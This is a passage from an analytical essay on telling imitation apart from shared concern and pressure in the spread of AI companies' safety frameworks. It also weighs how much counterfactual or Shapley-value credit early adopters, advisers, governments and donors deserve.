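Suppose three companies have levels of concern of 2, 4 and 6, so the average is 4. If *β*, the strength of influence, is 0.5 and there is no shared pressure, the average score is 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8. If *β* is zero and shared pressure adds 4 points to every company's score, the average is also 8. The individual scores are 6, 8 and 10 in both cases, so they can't distinguish influence from shared pressure either.

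| Company's own concern | Score with influence but no pressure | Score with pressure but no influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 6 | 0.5 × 8 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

A second group of companies would help only if we knew something about the pressure on it. Suppose its average concern is 6. With influence and no pressure, its average score would be 12. With no influence and the same 4 points of pressure as before, it would be 10, so we could tell the two explanations apart. But governments may put the most pressure on the companies that are already most concerned, perhaps because those companies have the most capable models. If the pressure on the second group is 6 points, its average score is 12 without any influence. If pressure always rises with concern in this way, adding more groups will not help us tell the explanations apart.

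Researchers also need to know which companies belong to the group, and Manski found that they can't infer this from behaviour alone. For example, they couldn't tell from the adoption dates whether xAI counts as one of Anthropic's close rivals.

Dates help researchers rule out some influence, because a later framework can't have influenced an earlier one. But Shalizi and Thomas show that a version of the problem of telling influence from likeness remains even when researchers know exactly who has ties to whom and who acted first.

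### When one trait affects both ties and behaviour

Their argument concerns a trait that researchers can't observe. For AI companies, it might be how worried a company's leaders are about catastrophe. This worry affects what the company publishes and also whom its leaders keep in touch with. In the diagram below, each arrow means that one thing affects another:

earlier adopter's framework ← earlier adopter's worry → tie ← later adopter's worry → later adopter's framework

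Even if the earlier framework had no influence on the later one, researchers who study companies with ties would still find that the first predicts the second. The earlier framework is evidence that the company behind it is worried, and the tie is evidence that the other company is worried too, which would make it more likely to publish a framework of its own.

Likeness alone can look like strong influence. Suppose half of all companies are worried, and that a worried company has an 80% chance of publishing a framework while an unworried one has a 20% chance. Suppose also that in 90% of pairs with a tie, both companies are worried or both are unworried, and that neither company affects the other. If one company in such a pair publishes this year, the other has a 64% chance of publishing next year. If the first company doesn't publish, the chance is only 36%. For pairs chosen at random, the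 chance is 50% either way.

Comparing companies that behaved alike at the start may not show whether one influenced the other. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, explains why with an invented story about two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends after injuries force them both to give up running. Pat gains weight within a few months, while Lee takes the whole school year. Someone who knew their weights in September could still wrongly conclude that Lee followed Pat, because the injuries affect weight gradually and at different speeds. Two worried companies could likewise have had equally thin policies in early 2023 and published frameworks at different times without one influencing the other.

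Another way to separate influence from similarity uses one-sided ties. If a person names a friend who doesn't name them back, influence should run mainly from the friend, whereas similarity would seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of a network of 400 people who had a hidden trait but did not influence each other. The apparent effects still differed between the two directions, and the difference had the same sign in about 77% of the runs, rather than the roughly half expected if similarity worked equally both ways. So even if small AI companies seemed to follow Anthropic much more than Anthropic followed them, that would not prove imitation.

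Researchers can separate influence from homophily if they can measure everything about the trait that affects behaviour, or everything about it that affects ties. Otherwise they need very strong assumptions, and Shalizi and Thomas show that assuming every effect is linear isn't enough. Researchers can't use any statistical technique to determine whether the available measures capture the trait, because that depends on the companies themselves.

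### Companies founded by former colleagues

Anthropic and OpenAI have this kind of tie, because former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. Worry about AI may have brought these people together at OpenAI and, years later, led both companies to publish frameworks. OpenAI was already acting on this worry by testing GPT-4 before it had a framework to copy. The fact that OpenAI followed Anthropic quickly is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it would be for a company with equally close ties but no history of concern. Later staff moves between the companies create the same difficulty, because people often choose employers who share their views.

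Researchers could try to measure a company's concern by what its founders had written, or by the share of its staff who worked on catastrophic risks before September 2023. Both measures would miss private convictions, and they would overstate the concern of a company that talks about danger mainly to attract researchers.

Former colleagues aren't always alike, and some people leave to found a rival because they disagree with their employer. If two companies with close ties differ in how much they care about safety, that difference could hide influence between them and lead researchers to underestimate imitation.

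Controlling for concern can also hide influence. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, each person had one of two fixed traits and chose repeatedly between two options. People made their first choices at random, then almost always copied a randomly chosen friend. Friends tended to share a trait. After 3,000 rounds, one option had become associated with one trait, although the trait had never directly affected anyone's choice. If safety frameworks spread this way among companies with concerned leaders, concern would look like the cause, and researchers who controlled for it could miss some of the imitation.

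### How much apparent influence was really likeness

The best-known attempt to measure this error is by Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*. They studied Yahoo! Go, a mobile service that Yahoo launched in July 2007, using data on 27.4 million users of the company's instant messenger. By the end of October, 532,365 of them had adopted the service. The percentage of contacts who had also adopted it was five times higher for adopters than for other users.

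Aral and colleagues first compared users who had at least one friend on the service with users chosen at random. In the first two-week comparison, those with a friend on it were nine times as likely to adopt. For a fairer comparison, they used 46 facts about each user, such as location, type of phone and how many news or sports pages the user viewed, to estimate the user's chance of having a friend who had adopted. They then paired each user who had such a friend with one who was equally likely to have one but didn't. The ratio fell to about three.

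The error was larger for users with four or more friends on the service, for whom the random comparison made influence look seven times as strong as the matched comparison did. Aral and colleagues put these overestimates at 300–700%. Among all adopters with a friend on the service, likeness accounted for just over half of the adoptions and influence for at most 49.8%.

That figure is a maximum because matching can't remove likeness that the 46 facts missed, a limitation Shalizi and Thomas also point out. Later work suggests that such likeness can matter a good deal. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (2020), Easley, Patacchini and colleagues inferred people's preferences from their earlier choices in a different network. Matching people on those preferences reduced the apparent influence significantly more than matching them on observable characteristics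 did.

The overestimate for Yahoo! Go was greatest soon after the launch, because the earliest adopters were especially similar to their friends who had also adopted. The same error could occur in studies of safety frameworks. Imitation seems most plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which followed Anthropic first, but they probably also resembled Anthropic more than most later adopters did. Matching can't separate imitation from similarity here, because it would require a company much like OpenAI that had never heard of Anthropic's policy.

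Confounding can even create the appearance of influence where none is possible. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested a method that other researchers had used to argue that health conditions spread between friends. Most famously, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used it in 2007 to conclude that obesity spreads this way. According to *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine* (2010), a critique of their work, they predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from that person's status at the previous one and a friend's status at both.

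Cohen-Cole and Fletcher applied this kind of analysis to between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents who had each named a friend. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height was associated with about 0.2 centimetres in the adolescent's own. Having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher call all three results significant, but only the height result is clear, because the 95% confidence intervals for acne and headaches include no effect. Yet a friend's height can't make an adolescent taller. When they adjusted for the friends' shared surroundings, all three associations became smaller and were no longer significant.

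AI companies are exposed to the same summits, laws and news. Monthly terms in an event-history model can account for these, much like the advertising figure in the tetracycline study, but only to the extent that they affect every company equally. The terms would not account for conditions that only some companies share, such as recruiting from the same small group of researchers or answering to the same regulator.

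### Practices that rivals could not have copied

Researchers could run a similar check, which statisticians call a negative control, on AI companies. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, define one type as an outcome that the supposed cause is known not to affect. To be useful, the outcome must still be subject to the same confounders. If the method finds an effect on that outcome, something other than influence is producing the apparent effect.

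Researchers could test whether similar timing is good evidence of imitation by studying a practice that AI companies keep confidential, such as an internal group that reviews dangerous models. They could find out when each company set up its group, leaving out any that rivals had heard of, since a company can't copy a group it doesn't know about. If the companies with the closest ties still tended to set up their groups soon after one another, the same pattern in their published frameworks would be poor evidence of imitation.

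*Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (2018) proposes using earlier behaviour for the same purpose. Anthropic's framework of September 2023 can't have affected whether other companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities in 2022. If the companies with the closest ties to Anthropic were already doing more of this testing that year, they differed from the rest before they had a framework to imitate.

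Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen combine two negative controls to correct an estimate of influence as well as detect bias in it. In a study of friends, the controls might be a person's headaches and their friend's. The correction needs extra assumptions and far more data than a dozen companies can provide.

The simple check is feasible now because it requires only interviews and records of past practices, but with eleven later adopters it could detect only a very large bias. Even if it found no bias, confounding could remain, since a hidden trait might lead companies to publish frameworks but not to set up review groups.

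### Shocks and experiments

Influence is easier to tell from likeness when something changes one company's behaviour without directly affecting another's. In *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, Aral and Nicolaides (2017) used the weather in this way, with five years of data on about 1.1 million runners whose devices shared every run with their friends. Rain in one city discourages people there from running but has no direct effect on a friend in a city where it is dry. If the friend also runs less that day, influence is the likely reason.

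Aral and Nicolaides estimated that when friends run an extra kilometre, it leads a person to run about 0.3 kilometres more on the same day. Ordinary statistical models that controlled for characteristics such as age, gender and weight overstated this influence by 72–81%.

If a data-centre failure delayed one company's new model and its planned safeguards, a rival's response would not clearly show whether the rival was copying that company. If the rival's safeguards also came later, it may have been waiting for the first company's example. But the delay would also ease competition between the two, and the rival might postpone its own model and safeguards for that reason.

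Laws that apply only to large developers are another possible shock, because they push some companies to publish and leave smaller competitors free to choose. But the smaller companies also know about the law and may expect it to apply to them once they grow. Researchers would also need many such shocks, so this design isn't feasible for the original frameworks. It could become feasible for later practices if enough companies face different rules or delays.

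A randomised experiment would be a more reliable way to tell influence from likeness. Researchers would offer a random selection of companies help with adopting a practice, then check whether those companies' competitors adopted it sooner than other companies did. Because chance decided which companies were offered help, likeness between competitors would not explain a consistent difference.

Fafchamps and Quinn (2018), in *Networks and Manufacturing Firms in Africa*, ran an experiment quite close to this. They linked managers at random and randomly chose which ones received certain information. J-PAL's *Generating Social Connections for Better Business Practices Among Firms* gives the sample as 337 managers in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Zambia. Only registering for value-added tax and having a current account at a bank clearly spread. All three countries were making large changes to their value-added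 tax laws at the time, which may have given managers a reason to watch what others were doing about the tax. If so, imitation and common pressure worked together, as they may have done when AI companies prepared for the Paris summit.

METR could run such an experiment by offering help with risk reports to half of the leading AI companies, chosen at random. There are too few of these companies for a clear result, and METR might not want to refuse help to the others. An experiment with smaller developers would be more practical. If 300 start-ups took part and a quarter adopted the practice, the 75 adoptions would be slightly more than the 65 needed to detect a doubling of the adoption rate, provided that half of the start-ups competed closely with one that had received help. But start-ups may copy each other for different reasons than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, and an experiment now can't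 show what happened in 2023.

### What companies had planned before a rival acted

Internal records are the most promising source of evidence about frameworks that already exist. They can show what a company planned to do before its rival acted, which is much closer to what it would have done without the rival. Using them also doesn't require finding a second company that is similar in every other way.

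For OpenAI, the most useful records would be drafts, emails and minutes from the months before and after 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its policy. If a draft from August already limited the development of dangerous models as well as their release, OpenAI did not take that limit from Anthropic's policy. If the limit first appeared in October, next to a comment that Anthropic had one, that would be strong evidence of imitation. The same limit without the comment would be much weaker evidence, because the British government had also asked companies about their safety policies that September.

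Even complete records would leave some doubt. Companies abandon or delay many plans, so a draft from August doesn't prove that OpenAI would have published a framework in December. People at OpenAI could also have known about Anthropic's intentions from its announcement in March. Researchers would therefore need to know what the drafters had read and heard, and might have to interview them.

The main obstacle is access to the companies' internal documents. Companies have little reason to reveal that they copied a competitor, and if they choose which documents to release, they can leave out the awkward ones. The consumers' lawsuit over the slowdown may not help, because it concerns much later decisions. A company could let an independent researcher read its files in confidence and publish only the conclusions. For future practices, companies could deposit dated drafts of their safety policies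 with an outside body, which would keep them sealed for a few years.

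## How much credit an early adopter deserves

An early adopter's counterfactual credit is the difference it made, compared with what would have happened without it. For each company that followed, this credit has two parts. The first is how much sooner the follower adopted the practice, multiplied by the value of that time, and the second is any change in the quality of what it adopted. Even clear proof that OpenAI imitated Anthropic would not show how much good the imitation did, because without Anthropic's example OpenAI might have published the same framework a week later, or a much weaker one a year later.

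Credit = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*v*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*T*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *q*<sub>*i*</sub>]

Here *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the month follower *i* adopted, and *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the month it would have adopted without the first adopter. The value of having the follower's framework in place for one month is *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of any improvement in its content. The first adopter's own framework may also do good, but that doesn't depend on anyone following.

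### A worked example

Suppose one rival publishes a framework 3 months after the first adopter and another after 8 months, roughly as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Suppose also that both would have published after 12 months if the first adopter had kept its policy private. Then the first rival published 9 months sooner and the second 4 months sooner, a total gain of 13 company-months.

The rivals may not have been imitating the early adopter. If there is a 40% chance that they were, and a 60% chance that they would have published on the same dates anyway, the expected gain is 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 company-months.

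The 12 months and the 40% are both invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table keeps the 40% fixed and changes only the date when the rivals would otherwise have published. In the last row, they would have waited for the Paris summit.

| Both rivals would otherwise have published after | Company-months gained if they imitated | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 13 | 5.2 |
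| 17 months | 23 | 9.2 |

Changes in the quality of a rival's framework can matter as much as changes in its timing. Suppose the first rival copied a limit on developing dangerous models that it would otherwise have left out, and the limit makes its framework worth a quarter more for three years. That adds 0.25 × 36 = 9 company-months, as much as publishing nine months sooner.

Copying can also make a framework worse. Anthropic now says that preset capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". If rivals copied such levels but would otherwise have found something better, the first adopter deserves negative credit for the quality of their frameworks.

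### When either cause would have been enough

Counterfactual credit resembles the but-for test, in which courts consider whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal and tort law.

The test gives strange results when an effect is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment that Cynthia's passes through his brain. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would have died without Alice's shot, and also without Cynthia's.

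A safety framework could have two sufficient causes. Suppose either Anthropic's example or the British government's request would have been enough for Google DeepMind to publish its framework in May 2024. Removing only one would not have changed the date, so neither Anthropic nor the government gets any credit under the but-for test. Yet if both had been absent, Google DeepMind might not have published a framework that spring.

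Courts reject this result for harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's acts were each enough to cause the harm, courts hold every culpable person liable. If one sufficient cause takes effect before another can, as when a man is dead before a second bullet reaches him, only the person behind the first cause is liable. These rules identify who is responsible, but not how much of the effect to attribute to each person.

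Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method that does divide it. To find a cause's Shapley value, we list every order in which the causes could have arrived, work out how much this cause added in each order, and take the average:

Shapley value of *i* = (1 / *n*!) × Σ<sub>orders</sub> [value with *i* and all earlier causes − value with the earlier causes only]

A set of *n* causes can arrive in *n*! orders. Suppose a first adopter and a government together brought frameworks forward by 10 company-months, and either alone would have had the same effect. If the first adopter arrives first, it adds 10 and the government adds nothing. The reverse holds if the government arrives first. Averaged over the two orders, each has a Shapley value of 5.

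| | Either would have been enough | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| First adopter's but-for credit | 0 | 10 |
| Government's but-for credit | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of but-for credits | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 5 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and causes that contribute equally get equal shares. Sempere applies them to the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each gets zero credit under the but-for test but half under the Shapley value.

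However, the Shapley value is 5 in both columns of the table, although the two situations call for opposite decisions. The first adopter's silence would have lost nothing if either cause would have been enough alone, and everything if both were needed. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to share praise afterwards, but a company deciding whether to act needs to know what would change if it did.

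The shares also depend on how we count the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state of 10 million people vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity raises this to 35% by sending reminders. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 for the same work. Anthropic's share would also depend on whether we treated the governments at Seoul as one cause or several.

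### Influence through governments and advisers

A first adopter may have more effect through governments than through rivals that imitate it. Suppose the Seoul deadline brought forward the frameworks of six companies by a year each, or 72 company-months. Suppose also that Anthropic's example raised the chance of governments setting such a deadline from 80% to 100%. Anthropic's expected credit for the deadline is then 0.2 × 72 = 14.4 company-months, nearly three times the 5.2 from direct imitation.

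Adding up credits like these counts some company-months more than once. Without the governments, all 72 company-months would have been lost, so their counterfactual credit is 72. Anthropic's 14.4 is part of that figure, so adding the two gives 86.4 company-months of credit for a deadline that produced only 72. If Anthropic would not have written its policy without METR's advice, METR can also claim the same 14.4. Each claim may be correct about what would have happened without that organisation, but overlapping claims can't meaningfully be added together.

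An adviser may also have influenced both the first adopter and the government. Suppose neither would have acted without the adviser, but once the adviser had supplied the idea, either one alone could have brought other companies' frameworks forward by 12 company-months. The table shows how much each of the three adds in every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Adviser | First adopter | Government |
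|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, first adopter, government | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Adviser, government, first adopter | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| First adopter, adviser, government | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| First adopter, government, adviser | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Government, adviser, first adopter | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Government, first adopter, adviser | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Under the but-for test, the adviser gets all 12 and the others get nothing. Under Shapley values, the adviser still gets two-thirds. Sempere finds the same proportions for an employer with one job and two qualified applicants. With three applicants, the employer's share rises to three-quarters and each applicant's falls to about 8%. Similarly, the more companies that were ready to adopt METR's idea first, the smaller the share of the credit for the one that did.

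METR was probably not this essential, since researchers at the leading companies were already thinking along similar lines. The calculation also divides credit in a way most people would not call fair. A company that was merely ready to act gets the same share as one that took the risk of going first, just as Sempere's rejected applicant gets as much as the one who does the job.

### Whether someone else would soon have gone first

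In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes their remark on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

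In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton took this idea further with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

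If safety frameworks were a response to causes the companies shared, the first adopter deserves little credit for the basic idea. Companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities and METR was already proposing what to do about the results, so on this view another company would soon have adopted a framework if the first had not.

But lists of simultaneous discoveries don't show how often they happen, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both kinds. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that another researcher reaches the result first on about 2.5% of projects. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins.

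If an idea has a 2–3% chance of being published by someone else each year, the chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years is 54–67%. More important ideas attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody will publish within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas probably have plenty of potential discoverers, but that the details do not.

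These rates come from scientific research and don't transfer directly to company policy, since a company can know about an idea for years without adopting it. Still, the distinction between ideas and details fits the frameworks quite well. Several groups were close to the idea that test results should trigger safeguards. Far fewer people would likely have compared AI risks to biosafety levels, or promised a pause in training, if Anthropic had not. Anthropic's best claim to credit may therefore be that it improved rivals' frameworks, at least where they adopted details they would otherwise have left out.

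Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added two cautions about the inevitability of discoveries. We usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so we can't say how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. When several scientists make the same discovery, we also shouldn't regard all but one of them as superfluous, because scientists sometimes publish a finding that everyone ignores, and independent repetition makes others more likely to notice it.

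The second caution is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserve some of the credit for making frameworks a norm, even if they copied Anthropic. If Anthropic had remained the only company with a framework, officials could have dismissed it as eccentric. By the time of the Seoul summit, three leading developers had published frameworks.

### Why a few months can matter

Even an inevitable invention can arrive late. Most of the 148 cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. A delay of a few years hardly matters in the history of the steamboat, but it matters more in AI safety, where Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards only 20 months after publishing its first policy.

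How much an earlier start matters depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose a company needs a year to build reliable safeguards against biological misuse, starts when it publishes its framework, and will have a dangerous model 20 months after the first adopter's policy. If it publishes 8 months after that policy, the safeguards will be ready just in time, so publishing after 3 months instead would make no difference for this purpose. Each month of delay beyond the eighth matters a great deal, because it adds a month in which the company has to hold back the model or release it without the safeguards. If it publishes after 12 months, the safeguards will be four months late.

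Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise the assumption that the next unit of effort will achieve about as much as the last. They imagine a farmer with a rock that only two people together can lift. The first person achieves nothing alone, so someone who looked only at that result would never send for a second. Norms can change just as unevenly. They also discuss footbinding in China, which persisted for a thousand years because families feared that daughters with unbound feet would not find husbands. Once a large enough minority had given it up, the practice ended within a generation.

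Nobody has shown how many frameworks governments needed to see before they would ask the whole industry for one. If they needed three, Anthropic's policy had little measurable effect until Google DeepMind published its framework, and then a large effect at once. In that case, an assessment in early 2024 would have missed most of the policy's value.

Early adopters also influence how people judge later ones. A company that wanted to score well on METR's checklist, for example, had a reason to include what the first three frameworks contained. That influence could last for years, preserving the early adopters' mistakes along with their good ideas.

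### What a company should weigh before going first

A company should adopt a practice first if the direct benefits and the expected influence on others are worth more than the cost. If the practice has no direct benefit and costs as much as 4 company-months are worth, the expected gain of 5.2 company-months in the example justifies adopting it first. If rivals would have adopted it after 9 months anyway, the expected gain is 2.8 company-months, which is less than the cost.

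Rivals are most likely to copy a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a framework, and less likely to copy the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that slowed its research for years to reach that level would give up a great deal, and rivals would have little reason to do the same.

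For such safeguards, it may be better for a company to promise to adopt them if its competitors do. This protects the company from carrying the burden alone, and gives rivals a reason to act that an unconditional promise wouldn't. But if every company waits for the others, none will adopt the safeguards, and a government may need to require them all to act together.

### What donors should support

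Donors who want AI companies to adopt better safety practices could support a company that sets a good example, an adviser such as METR, or a campaign for regulation. Credit for past improvements is a poor guide to this choice, because a donation can only affect future ones.

An adviser may deserve much of the credit for the 2023 frameworks, but another donation to it might achieve little if other donors would have paid for the same work. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without the charity, a government department would have spent $500,000 on nets. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable, so the charity's counterfactual impact is equivalent to $750,000 of nets. A donation to a leading AI company would probably change even less, since large investors already provide far more money.

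Regulation can reach companies that wouldn't follow another company's example, including those that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a safety framework. Its benefits also arrive very unevenly over time. A donor who judged the campaign for California's SB 1047 by its results in 2024 would have stopped giving after the veto, but the bill helped lead to SB 53 a year later.

The comparison depends on guesses that nobody can check. Suppose a grant to an adviser has a 50% chance of bringing one company's framework forward by six months, for an expected gain of 3 company-months. The same grant to a campaign might raise the chance of a new law by one percentage point. If the law would bring forward ten companies' frameworks by three years each, the expected gain is 0.01 × 360 = 3.6 company-months. That makes the campaign slightly better, but if the increase were only half a percentage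 point, its expected gain would fall to 1.8 and the adviser would be better. Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could in principle handle lumpy benefits but needs far more information than donors ever have. They conclude that donors should accept a less precise ranking of charities.

Donors should also talk to each other. Sempere describes two donors with $1,000 each. One project needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two others need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If each donor expects the other to support the large project, each can claim credit for all 15 units by joining in, but for only 10 by funding a smaller project. Both therefore fund the large project, although they could have produced 20 units by funding the two smaller ones. AI donors could make the same mistake if they all funded one prominent company's or adviser's work because each thought their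 own contribution was essential.

### Whether a safety-minded company should stay at the frontier

Setting an example is only part of Anthropic's case for building some of the most capable models. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also believes that if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", and less responsible developers could take the lead. Staying at the frontier also makes its example more effective, because rivals are more likely to imitate a serious competitor, and only a company with something to lose can show that a restriction doesn't do too much harm to its business.

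Critics answer that a company at the frontier also sets a commercial example. Several of Anthropic's founders helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that model encouraged other companies to train much larger ones. In October 2024, Anthropic released an early version of a model that could operate a computer, and rivals soon offered similar products. Companies have a stronger financial reason to copy a popular product than a safety policy. If rivals imitate Anthropic enough for it to deserve credit for their safety frameworks, it probably also deserves some blame for speeding up AI progress.

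A faster race to build AI could easily cancel the benefit of an early adopter's example. Suppose Anthropic's example gives every company better safeguards two months sooner, but competition from Anthropic leads them to build dangerous models three months sooner. Each company would then have one month less to prepare for the danger than if Anthropic had never existed.

Anthropic's supporters often say that other companies would have built powerful models at about the same time anyway. That may be true, but critics can apply the same reasoning to safety frameworks. METR, the British government and OpenAI were already working on the problem, so rivals might have published frameworks at about the same time without Anthropic. It is inconsistent to use this argument to discount the harm a company does but ignore it when giving the company credit for its safety practices.

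The supporters' best reply is that the two cases differ. Companies make money from better models, so if one dropped out, many others would still push progress forward. Few make money from promising to pause, so the first company to promise is harder to replace. This argument is quite persuasive for the summer of 2023, before any company had published a framework. It is less persuasive for the frameworks of February 2025, when companies had a deadline to meet, unless Anthropic was an important reason for the deadline.

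Critics also doubt that influencing the industry requires being at the frontier. METR and Senator Wiener both promoted responsible scaling without training any models. Williams and Freund, who view Anthropic's new policy fairly positively, argue that if the main problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. They think it is doing less than its own reasoning implies it should.

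On these invented figures, Anthropic's direct and indirect influence brought safety frameworks forward by about 20 company-months in total. That is worth having, but even a modest increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh it. Setting an example therefore supports staying at the frontier only if the company speeds up the race very little. Otherwise, the case for staying has to rest on other benefits, such as the company's safety research.

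### Blame for spreading weaker terms

The same formula applies when rivals follow a company in weakening their commitments, except that the value is negative. Anyone who thinks there is a 40% chance that rivals imitated Anthropic's first framework should start with a similar figure for the clause on reckless competitors, which Anthropic broadened before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own versions, though the evidence may then justify a different figure. The evidence points to little blame so far for the February 2026 revision, because rivals did not generally follow it.

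If a rival uses that revision only "as an excuse", as Williams and Freund fear, it already wanted to weaken its commitments. Anthropic would then be responsible for making the change easier and perhaps sooner, but not for all the harm, since the rival made its own choice. In law, a person's free and culpable act can relieve someone who acted earlier of liability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several conditions, including that the earlier person did not supply the motive. That condition would not clearly be met if a rival weakened its policy to keep up with Anthropic.

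The but-for test can also let everyone escape blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, though one release is enough to do all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of the damage. AI companies could reason the same way about dropping a safeguard. Each would be right that its own decision made no difference, even though together they removed the safeguard from the whole industry.

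The blame for dropping a commitment depends on what it would have achieved. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they consider it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not follow. If they are right, dropping the promise did less harm than its wording suggests, but making it also did less good, so Anthropic deserves less credit for any rival that copied it.
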